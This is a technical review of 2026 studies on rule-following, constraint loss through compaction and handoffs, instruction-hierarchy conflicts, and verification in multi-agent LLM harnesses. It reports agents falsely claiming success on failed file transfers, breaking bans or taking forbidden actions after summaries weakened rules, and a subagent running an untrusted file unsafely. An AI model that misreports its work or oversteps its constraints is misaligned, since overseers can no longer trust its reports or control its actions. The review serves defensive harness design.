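*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews two influential measurements from 2025. In IFScale, models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68 percent of them. AGENTIF tested models on long instructions from real agent applications, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30 percent of them.

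Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word limit and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of replies that followed every rule, out of 160 replies per model at each number of rules.

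| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The share of flawless replies would fall as rules are added even if a model followed each rule as reliably as before, because a single failure spoils a reply. That explains only part of the decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 80 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, about 60 percent of its replies would have been flawless, but none were. The task may explain some of the rest, because the essay had to fit dozens of required words within a word limit, and an orchestrator's rules rarely compete for space like that.

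Moving the rules from the system message to the user message did not reliably help. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules followed by five to seven percentage points for two models, lowered it by two to nine points for two others and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Adding headings and bullet points did not reliably help either.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) estimates how many rules a model can handle at once. Seven models copied meaningless text and replaced certain words according to a list. Their accuracy fell to half at between 10 and 36 rules, depending on the model. An earlier paper had estimated that one of them, GPT-4o mini, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent accuracy, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method and can't serve as a limit for system messages. The models also made replacements where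 no rule applied. An orchestrator making this kind of mistake might refuse to upgrade a package just because its name contained "payments".

The ten-line message in the dependency example is far shorter than any of these lists, but Anthropic's cookbook prompt is long enough for the number of rules to matter.

### Long runs and summaries

Agents can also follow rules less reliably as other text accumulates. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging session and later asked for a detailed incident report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs when the request came at turn 5 and 33 percent when it came at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with results for each rule showed a similar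 gap, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length.

These rules came from a file that the agent read, not from the system message. An incident report also lends itself to bullet points, and the model's earlier replies, which contained the incident number, may have reminded it to include the number. Bans do not always fail first, however. In an experiment in Kutomanov's review, when models had to do a second task at the same time, compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell most.

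Summaries are a more serious threat to bans. Many harnesses have a model summarise a long conversation and then continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It omitted 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch, a category that includes the payments rule. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a ban may exist only in the conversation.

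Repeated compaction increases the loss. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the agents had explicit instructions from the harness to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. More frequent compaction did not noticeably lower the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so a developer who looked only at task success would miss the problem. Zhu and colleagues say that an agent cannot recover from such an error once the original history is gone, because it bases all its later reasoning on the faulty summary.

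*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models still followed rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, after their conversation was compacted into a summary. With the full conversation in view, the models never broke a rule. After compaction, they broke a rule in 30 percent of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, they broke rules in 40 percent of the runs where the summary had left out the rule and in none where it had kept it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although each figure comes from only 15 runs.

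Chen placed the same rule in different parts of the prompt and found that compaction added no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message and by 33 when it was in a tool result. In the dependency example, line 6 would survive any number of summaries, but a ban that the user adds halfway through, such as "leave the database scripts alone", might be lost.

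### When instructions conflict

Developers train many models to give the system message priority over the user's message. *Control Illusion*, another 2025 study, showed that this priority could be weak. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava recount in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) that a claim of status in the user message, such as "CEO requires", influenced models more than the system role did.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 cases in which a user asked for something that the system message ruled out. On average, the models upheld the system message 84.6 percent of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3 percent and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4 percent. Models obeyed limits on a tool's permitted targets 91.5 percent of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2 percent of the time. The payments rule is more like those limits than the total ban,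 because it restricts which files an edit may change.

Stronger wording, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance across 99 conflicts from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. When the system message also prescribed the exact words of a refusal, compliance fell to 85.0 percent, at least partly because any reply without those words then counted as a failure, whether or not it followed the rule.

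Laddha and colleagues found that 14 open models followed the system message far less often. Their scenarios contained plain instructions that conflicted, such as two different places to save a file. In some, the system message gave one instruction and a later message gave another. Among replies that followed either instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the system message in 6 to 17 percent, Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 percent, and the two gpt-oss models in 63 and 76 percent.

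Weaker models explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the wording probably matters too. A request to break an explicit ban looks like a violation, while a later instruction to save a file somewhere else can pass for an update. A developer who wants a constraint to hold despite later requests should therefore say so in the constraint.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar division among eight models, with some favouring the system message, some favouring the user, and others favouring neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity still predicted which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity on four kinds of conflict raised its compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 percent. A model can therefore favour the user because of how it settles a conflict, not because it failed to register the rule.

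Two rules in the same system message can also contradict each other. The open models that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the earlier rule in 64 to 89 percent of such cases. The cookbook prompt's two lines on whether to delegate simple tasks conflict in this way. A model like those in the study would usually follow the first line without mentioning the second, since at most 2.9 percent of replies acknowledged a conflict. Giving each instruction a priority number helped some models, especially with reasoning switched on, but even with only two priority levels, no model respected them in as many as 95 percent of usable replies. Deleting one of the two lines is safer.

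### How a handoff weakens a rule

An orchestrator can obey a constraint itself and still fail to pass it on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with invented office tasks in which an action still needed approval. In one, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security review was missing.

In each run, a reviewer with full information identified the missing approval, a model wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff, the goal, some notes and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer was right in every run, so any mistake arose in the handoff or in the executor's response to it.

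Sun and colleagues break a blocking rule into four pieces of information: the action must stop, a specific condition is still unmet, a specific person or team can resolve it, and the agent may do something else in the meantime. In the control runs, the handoff carried the rule forward directly. In the other runs, the rule went through one of five transformations. The table shows the most damaging version of each.

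| Transformation | What happens to the rule | Rule deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Passes through directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression | Repeated summaries shorten it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | A later agent is left to sort out the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk surround it | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes a detail of an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
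| Precedent substitution | A similar past case stands in for approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The researchers counted a rule as preserved if the handoff still blocked the action until the missing approval arrived and kept the safe alternative, without reducing the rule to a caveat or something to check later. They counted a rule as deactivated if the handoff failed this test and also showed signs of weakening, such as a missing condition. They counted a forbidden action when the executor chose something that the original policy ruled out, regardless of the handoff's wording.

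The preservation score relied partly on labels from the model that had written the handoff, which might have mislabeled its own text. Five other models therefore rated 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. When a majority of them agreed on whether the rule was still in force, their verdict matched the original score 93 percent of the time. Agreement with the original score was only 65 percent on whether the handoff named someone responsible.

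### Why a deactivated rule does not always lead to a forbidden action

Repeated compression deactivated more rules than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The two results can differ because deactivation is judged from the handoff, while forbidden actions depend on what the executor does after reading it. A compressed handoff can omit the approver's name and the safe alternative, so that the rule counts as deactivated, but still contain enough to make the executor stop. Ownership deferral suggests that somebody will deal with the approval later, which gives the executor a reason to go ahead.

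That explanation fits the examples, but the experiment did not isolate it. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the ownership runs used a single handoff, while the compression runs simulated several steps within one reply.

Sun and colleagues tested more directly which information affects the executor. They produced weakened handoffs for 64 cases, then added back either one of four pieces of information or all four.

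| Information restored | Example | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition | "Security approval is missing" | 73.4% |
| Responsible party | "Security must approve this" | 21.9% |
| Safe alternative | "Request approval instead" | 10.9% |
| Instruction to stop | "This blocks sending" | 0% |
| All four | | 0% |

The instruction to stop prevented every forbidden action, although 73 percent of the handoffs with only that repair still counted as deactivated. Stating only that approval was missing had little effect, so an executor can know about a problem without treating it as a reason to stop.

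The executor's own instructions also had a large effect. Its default instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not let a caveat stop it, so a rule that had turned into a caveat was likely to fail. When the researchers reran the 64 unrepaired handoffs with an instruction to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. The handoffs were still defective, so an agent without that instruction could still act on them wrongly.

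These rates don't measure how often constraints disappear in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately created pressure to weaken them. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning took one in 58.3 percent of its runs. The experiment does show that a correct finding at one stage can be weakened before the next, even when the text still mentions the topic.

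### The payments rule, rewritten three times

Suppose the developer in the dependency example adds a subagent that plans the upgrades. The orchestrator writes a summary for it, receives a plan and uses the plan to write a delegation message. The payments rule could change like this:

```
System message:      Do not change anything in the payments/ folder.

Summary:             payments/ is a sensitive folder with its own owners.

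Plan:                Group 3: upgrade the date library. payments/ also
                     uses it, so check with the owners if a change there
                     looks risky.

Delegation message:  Upgrade the date library to version 3 and update
                     the code that calls it. Note that payments/ has
                     its own owners.
```

The summary describes the folder but leaves out the ban. The plan replaces the ban with an optional check and leaves whoever does the work to judge the risk. The delegation message omits the check, and its instruction to update the code that calls the library now covers the payments folder, so a subagent that edits the folder would be following its instructions. Yet all four texts mention payments, so a developer who searched for the word might conclude that the rule was still there.

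The orchestrator still has the rule in its system message and might catch the edit when it reads the diff. A planner can't check for violations unless somebody gives it the rule. Even a planner that cannot edit files, like the built-in Plan subagent in Claude Code, can write a plan that leads another agent to break the rule.

### Repeating the rule

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in every delegation message, word for word. Line 6 forbids the edit but doesn't say what to do if an upgrade requires one, so a better version would contain all four pieces of information:

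```
Do not change anything in the payments/ folder. Only the user can
permit a change there. If the upgrade needs one, restore the old
version and report the package as blocked.
```

This is 31 words. Across the 14 groups in the example, it would add several hundred tokens, which is very little for a run that involves reading code and testing 40 packages. Chen used a similar method to counter compaction, reinserting each rule after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30 percent to zero.

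Sun and colleagues also found no forbidden actions after restoring all four pieces of information to weakened handoffs. Besides adding sentences, their repair corrected the handoff's status labels and replaced its recommended action with the safe alternative, so the added sentences alone might have had a smaller effect.

An orchestrator that has to copy the rule 14 times may forget it once or paraphrase it. The harness can avoid this by appending the text automatically, which works well for a few rules. With fifty, every subagent would face the kind of overload that Eliav measured, and most of the rules would be irrelevant to its part of the task. Letting the orchestrator choose the relevant rules saves space but brings back the risk that it leaves out one the subagent needs.

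### Passing the rule as data

A developer can instead define fixed fields for constraints and require every handoff to include them:

```
forbidden_paths:  ["payments/"]
permission_from:  user
if_change_needed: restore the old version and report as blocked
```

The fields make it less likely that a ban will be reworded as a mere comment. Sun and colleagues tested a form of compression that kept the rule's structure. It deactivated 27.8 percent of rules, compared with 97.2 percent for repeated compression without that structure, and led to no forbidden actions. But more than a quarter of the handoffs still lost something important, so a model should not have to refill the fields at every step. Ordinary code can copy them unchanged, and the harness can prevent a subagent from starting if any field is empty.

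This adds design work for the developer, because somebody has to choose the fields before the run and update them when the user adds a rule. A list of folders is easy to represent as a field, but a rule like "avoid changes that would surprise the payments team" is harder. The subagent can also read an accurate field and still break the rule.

### Enforcing the rule in the harness

For a rule that code can check, the harness can block the forbidden action whether or not the subagent knows about the rule. The developer then has to decide where to put the check. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes placing it at the deepest level of delegation that still has the information to evaluate the rule. If the rule originates at level i and the action takes place at level j, the check belongs at

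```
j' = max { k : i ≤ k ≤ j, and the rule can be evaluated at level k }
```

In the dependency example, the orchestrator is level 0 and the subagent is level 1. The payments rule can be checked at level 1 because the subagent's editing tool receives the path of each file. A rule that at most five packages may end up blocked needs a count across all the groups. Each subagent knows only about its own group, so that check has to stay at level 0. Besanson aims to prevent rules from silently disappearing because a subagent lacks the information to evaluate them.

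The proposal also allows a subagent to take only those actions permitted to both it and everyone above it in the chain, so delegation can never widen permissions. If the orchestrator may not edit the payments folder, it cannot get around the ban by delegating to a subagent whose credentials allow the edit.

When a subagent cannot evaluate a strict rule, the orchestrator is supposed to check it before handing over the task, but at that point neither agent may know which files the work will affect. The orchestrator can check a budget before delegating, but it can check edits only after they are made. Checking afterwards is acceptable for changes it can undo, but too late for an email. Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task, where it allowed no violations of strict rules as long as the checks were exact. That result follows almost directly from the design, since the harness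 blocked every action that failed a check. The test doesn't show how often developers would write a check that misses something.

Enforcement also takes time. A subagent several levels down inherits checks from every level above it, and under Besanson's rules it must refuse a call if it cannot finish those checks in the time allowed. An overly broad check can also block legitimate work. For example, a check that blocks all writes to the payments folder would stop a test run that writes a temporary file there. For rules with exceptions, Zhu and colleagues' system asks the user for permission before high-risk actions, which takes up the user's attention.

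A block in the harness works best when the delegation message also repeats the rule. If the harness rejects an edit and gives the reason, that explanation reaches the subagent only after it has planned, and perhaps half finished, an upgrade that it now has to undo. If the delegation message still omits the rule, the next subagent can waste the same work.

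## Do instructions to verify lead to better checking?

Instructions to verify make agents run more checks but only slightly increase the number of tasks they solve. In a comparison of 17 ways to add checking to a coding agent, a separate critic improved results more than an instruction did and cost much less than sending every agent back to check its own work. An orchestrator that reviews its subagents has some of the critic's advantages, but only if it examines their work and not just their reports.

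### Four points at which to add a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), using seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model worked without subagents on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, normally with three attempts at each. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench problems.

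The simplest design is an initial instruction of about 80 words that begins "When you're done, don't just re-read your work - actually run it." It tells the agent to use the product as a user would, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong. One version puts this text in the system message, and another puts it in the user message.

In the second group of designs, the harness sends a similar text as a reminder, either after each edit or every third turn once editing has begun. It sends at most four reminders.

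Completion gates act when the agent tries to finish. The harness sends one message, lets the agent continue and accepts its next attempt to stop. The mildest message is an instruction to reread the changes, and others are instructions to run them. The harshest is a claim that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete. No such pass has taken place, and agents with a correct solution receive the same message. Some gates also act once 80 percent of the time limit has passed.

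In independent review, the critic is always Qwen3.7-Plus, the cheaper model. It starts in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs it also reads the full record of the agent's work. The critic must list the task's requirements, test each one by running the product, and report any that the agent has not met. It may not change the product. The agent then revises its work, and the harness accepts the revisions without a second review.

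### Average gains and their cost

The table gives the average change in percentage points and the cost relative to the baseline, including the critic's work and any revisions.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system message | +3.3 | 1.08× | +3.9 | 0.94× |
| Same instruction in the user message | +1.2 | 1.03× | −1.1 | 0.93× |
| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
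| Gate: early request to recheck | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Gate: rejection (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Independent review (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The other four gates, which prompted the agent to reread or run its work when it stopped, changed scores by +0.7 to +4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to +1.5 points on SWE-bench.

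On Terminal-Bench, the system-message instruction added about 4 points for each 10 percent increase in cost, compared with at most 1 point for a rejection gate and between 2.4 and 7.3 points for a critic. By this measure the instruction is as cost-effective as the critic, but it can't deliver as large a total gain. The ratio isn't meaningful on SWE-bench, where runs with the instruction cost less than the baseline. A developer could reasonably start with the instruction and add a critic if the remaining errors justify the expense. None of the 17 designs combines the two, so it is unknown whether their gains would add up.

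The cost figures are uncertain by a few percent. An agent whose work will go to a critic behaves like the baseline agent until it delivers, so review should always add to the cost. Where the cost with review was 1.00 times the baseline, the main agents must have happened to spend less in those runs. The critic also looks cheap partly because its output costs about a fifth as much as that of the Qwen models it reviewed, though it was more expensive than DeepSeek V4-Flash.

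More review raised accuracy further. On Terminal-Bench, one version of the critic brought average accuracy to 62.7 percent at $0.47 per run. A second round, after the agent had revised its work, brought it to 65.6 percent at $0.61. Using four critics and sending their findings to the agent together brought it to 65.8 percent at $0.62. Four successive rounds reached 66.1 percent but cost $0.77, because the main agent had to resume work after each one.

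### The spread across models

The averages hide large differences. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the change on Terminal-Bench and the second is the change on SWE-bench. The gate is the early version of rejection, which had the highest average of any gate. The critic saw only the task and the changes.

| Model | System-message instruction | Early rejection gate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
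| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.1 / +1.1 | +8.3 / +2.3 | +19.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 / −2.3 | +8.0 / +1.1 | +10.7 / +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | +6.0 / +6.9 | 0.0 / +11.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 / +2.3 | +17.9 / +4.6 | +9.5 / +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +4.8 / +4.6 | +1.2 / +9.2 | +3.6 / +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −2.4 / +2.3 | 0.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.0 / +12.6 | +7.1 / +11.5 | +7.1 / +13.8 |

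With the instruction in the user message, five of the seven models scored below their SWE-bench baseline, and Kimi scored 8.3 points below its Terminal-Bench baseline. Only two of the 17 designs lowered no model's score on either benchmark: the early rejection gate and a critic that read the agent's full record and tried to disprove each of its claims.

Many of the smaller changes could be chance. The scores differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, which suggests that each is based on roughly 85 runs. If those runs were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of nearly eight points. Repeated attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but a change of three or four points for one model is still weak evidence of a real effect.

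Some of the larger gains may also be inflated, because nearly all the designs share one set of baseline runs. A model that scored low by chance in those runs would appear to improve with every design. Both Qwen models beat their Terminal-Bench baseline with all 17 designs, and MiniMax did the same on SWE-bench, even with the gate that only told it to reread its changes. A low baseline wouldn't affect comparisons between designs. Kimi's result on SWE-bench is more convincing, because the four critics raised its score by 13.8 to 20.7 points while the other 13 designs changed it by between −6.9 and +5.7. Kimi also accounts for much of the critics' average gains on SWE-bench, which fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points without it.

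In a third test, people compared the results of 18 visual tasks, such as a playable game or an interactive lamp, without knowing which version had been checked. They preferred the baseline more often than the work done with the system-message instruction, by 3.2 percentage points. They preferred the work revised after a critic's review by 13.2 to 23.8 points, though Qwen3.8-Max's gains of 71 to 92 points account for much of this.

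### More checking without more solved tasks

The instructions had a modest effect, but not simply because agents ignored them. In the Terminal-Bench baseline, agents ran a recognised check before editing again after only 6 to 14 percent of their editing turns. When a reminder followed an edit, they ran one within two turns in 58 to 72 percent of cases. The two measures differ slightly, but agents clearly checked more often after reminders.

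*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for only 2.4 percent of the problems. When the prompt required them, it wrote tests for another 93.2 percent and used 19.8 percent more output tokens. It solved 359 problems with either prompt, as requiring tests gained it 27 problems and lost it 27 others. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and used 49 percent fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and used 33 percent fewer. Neither loss was statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a real loss of several percentage points.

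One explanation is that agents often test the wrong thing. On a typesetting task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi confirmed after a reminder that the document compiled without warnings, but it had replaced words that the task did not allow it to change. On a database task, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster query returned the same output as the original, but the query still missed the required speed. The AG2 prompt with a verification section may have worked better partly because a school mathematics problem has fewer separate requirements to overlook.

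### An extra test that helped and one that did damage

Two of the study's cases show that the same instruction can make one run succeed and another fail. In the first, MiniMax had to list a graph's directed edges in a file. Without the instruction, it inspected the file and counted the rows but missed the rule about which end of an edge to write first. With the instruction, it went back to that rule, found that its edges were reversed, corrected the file and passed.

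In the second, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a Git server that published two branches of a repository as web pages. It tested the pages in both runs, with and without the instruction. In the run with the instruction, it then deleted the repository to prepare for another test, and doing so also removed the script that published the pages. It rebuilt both but failed the final grading, while the run without the instruction passed.

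Kimi failed the same task after an early gate prompted it to recheck its work. It pushed test content to the live branches and never removed it. In both runs the agent tested on the system it had to deliver. An instruction to verify should therefore specify where to test as well as what to test, for example "run the tests in a copy of the repository". The critic's prompt does this by confining the critic's experiments to a temporary folder.

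In a third task, a gate and a critic each led to the discovery of the same defect. MiniMax had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an IP address, and its pattern missed dates that came before the address. In the baseline run, the pattern passed all 39 of MiniMax's own final tests but failed the grading. In another run, a critic tested a line with the date before the address and returned it as a counterexample. The gate rejected the work early on without indicating what was wrong, so MiniMax had to search without knowing whether there was a defect. It tried more cases, found the problem and fixed it. After a rejection of this kind, the typical model took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread the changes.

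### Why the critic did better

The critic differed from the self-checking agents in at least three ways. It had a fresh context, it was usually a model from another company, and its instructions were far more detailed. They required it to work out the expected answer independently and to ask where a solution that looked right could still be wrong. No design gave these instructions to the main agent, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the wording.

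Separate evidence suggests that a fresh context alone adds little. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had a model look for them under four conditions. The scores combine the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Who reviewed the work | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, without the earlier conversation | 28.6% |
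| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Subagent that knew the context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but it did not differ significantly from a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a later experiment by Song in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62 percent more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that second rounds helped, but in their experiment the agent revised its work between rounds and the critic had to test the revision by running it. Even so, the second round lowered Kimi's score by 2.4 points.

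A developer who can't afford a critic could try giving the critic's instructions to the main agent, especially the requirement to list every condition of the task before testing. Nobody has measured how well this works.

### From a coding agent to an orchestrator

An orchestrator that checks a subagent's work is already somewhat like the critic. It did not write the code or see the reasoning behind it, so it is less likely to repeat the subagent's assumptions. The recommended critic received only the task and the changes. In line 7 of the dependency example, the orchestrator is told to read the diff and run the tests, so it works from almost the same material.

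The critic's situation differed from an orchestrator's in three important ways. First, the critic had the user's original task, whereas an orchestrator writes the subagent's version of the task and may get it wrong. When GPT-5 asked its subagent about a song instead of a novel, a reviewer who saw only that delegation message would have approved the answer. Second, the critic could open the agent's workspace, whereas an orchestrator without access to the files can judge only the subagent's final message. Third, the main agent still had its own history when it received the critic's findings. An orchestrator often has to start a new subagent and include both the findings and the necessary background in the delegation message.

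An orchestrator can also delegate the check, but then it receives only another report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which one subagent added notes to an old program file from an untrusted source and checked the syntax without running the file. The orchestrator assigned a second subagent to verify the result. The second subagent ran the file, approved the work and presented the run as stronger evidence. The orchestrator agreed, although the record showed that running the file had been unsafe. The file happened to be harmless.

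With these differences in mind, line 7 of the dependency example could become:

```
7  After each report, start a reviewer. Give it the user's request,
   this whole message and the diff. It must run the tests in a copy
   of the repository and list every rule the change breaks, with the
   evidence. Send a group back only for a defect on that list.
```

The reviewer now has the payments rule even if the orchestrator left it out of the delegation message. The last sentence should prevent expensive revisions that have no specific cause, like those in the experiment on managers' authority. However, Zhang and colleagues reviewed one finished product per run. Fourteen reviews of small groups could cost relatively more, and they would miss problems that appear only when the groups are combined.

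### Finished and correct are different claims

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish a coordination contract, which specifies when the system may treat a task as finished, from a verification contract, which would have to establish something about the code. In their example of a coordination contract, the harness looks for the word "COMPLETE" in the agent's output, checks that no tasks remain open and waits for the agent to confirm this twice. All three conditions can hold when the code doesn't compile.

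The confusion often begins when a program searches a report for a phrase such as "tests: pass". The phrase may summarise a real test run, or the model may simply have written it. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but the distinction is easy to apply to the date library:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The subagent reports that it is done | The subagent has stopped |
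| Its report says that all tests pass | The subagent wrote that sentence |
| The orchestrator runs the tests | The existing tests pass |
| The installed version matches upgrades.txt | The upgrade took place |
| The diff contains no file under payments/ | The subagent obeyed line 6 |

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked seven models to copy a file to another site on a live storage service within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. The models missed the target in 23 of 56 runs and reported success in 21 of those. The agent had checked the state of the service before 20 of the 21 false reports, so lack of checking was rarely the reason. In six cases it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In five it treated the accepted transfer request as proof of arrival, and in four it read the size of the whole folder instead of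 the file's.

In a second comparison, the researchers gave agents the exact destination, the condition for success, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 to 8 of 56. Much of this drop probably came from the exact destination, because 10 agents sent the file to the wrong place without it and none did with it. The agents still reported six of the eight failures as successes.

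The team then added a completion gate, a small program that checked the service directly every three seconds for the file's size at the destination. It accepted the agent's report only if the file had arrived. Otherwise it waited or sent the agent back with the correct destination. All 56 runs under normal conditions ended with the file in place, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. The gate raised model spending by 5 to 17 percent for the two Claude models whose costs the researchers could measure.

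The rejection gates in Zhang and colleagues' study added 48 to 76 percent. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is partly due to the rejection gates reopening everything, while Orzechowski and colleagues' gate reopened only work that had failed its check. However, Orzechowski and colleagues' gate needs a condition that code can test, and it guarantees only that the condition is met, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would pass a size check.

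Orzechowski and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the runs from the agent's record alone, much as an orchestrator might judge a subagent's report. It accepted none of the 23 failed runs, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successful ones. A cautious reviewer that can't inspect the result may have no basis for approving good work, so telling it to be stricter would only cause more unnecessary revisions.

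### Which work to check

Checking every step can be wasteful. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested checks in which a coding agent proposes several next steps and a model picks the best one. The agent solved about 75.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified without these checks. With a check at every step, it solved 76.0 percent at 2.32 times the normal cost. With checks only when it was about to finish, which was 4 percent of steps, it solved 76.6 percent at 1.29 times the normal cost. Checking at regular intervals did not help as much. The solve rates were close, so the main benefit of selective checking was that it cost less than checking every step.

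Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them, and faults in the first step did the second most. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. In the dependency example, this would favour checking the final state of the repository and the initial grouping of packages. The study measured how much harm a fault does, but a developer would also want to know which steps fail most often.

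Another option is to give several subagents the same question and check only when they disagree. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) use a mathematical model, not real agents, to calculate when this works. In the model, nine workers vote yes or no. Normally each is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. In 10 percent of cases, all nine rely on the same bad evidence, and each is then wrong with a higher probability, r. A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time can replace the majority's answer.

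The best cases to check are those in which the majority is most likely to be wrong. For a unanimous vote, this probability is almost exactly

```
             0.1 × r⁹
P(wrong) = ─────────────────────
           0.1 × r⁹ + 0.9 × 0.8⁹
```

The numerator is the chance that the evidence is bad and all nine workers are wrong, and the other term in the denominator is the chance that the evidence is good and all nine are right. With r = 0.8, the result is 10 percent. With r = 0.9, it is 24.3 percent. The same calculation for every possible vote gives:

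| Vote | Majority wrong, r = 0.8 | Majority wrong, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When r is 0.8, the closest votes are the least reliable. Checking all 5–4 and 6–3 votes, about a quarter of the total, reduces the error rate from 11.6 to 7.9 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the same number of random checks. When r is 0.9, unanimous votes are the least reliable, and checking the close votes leaves an error rate of 10.0 percent, worse than the 9.4 percent from random checks. Checking the least reliable votes first lowers it to 6.7 percent.

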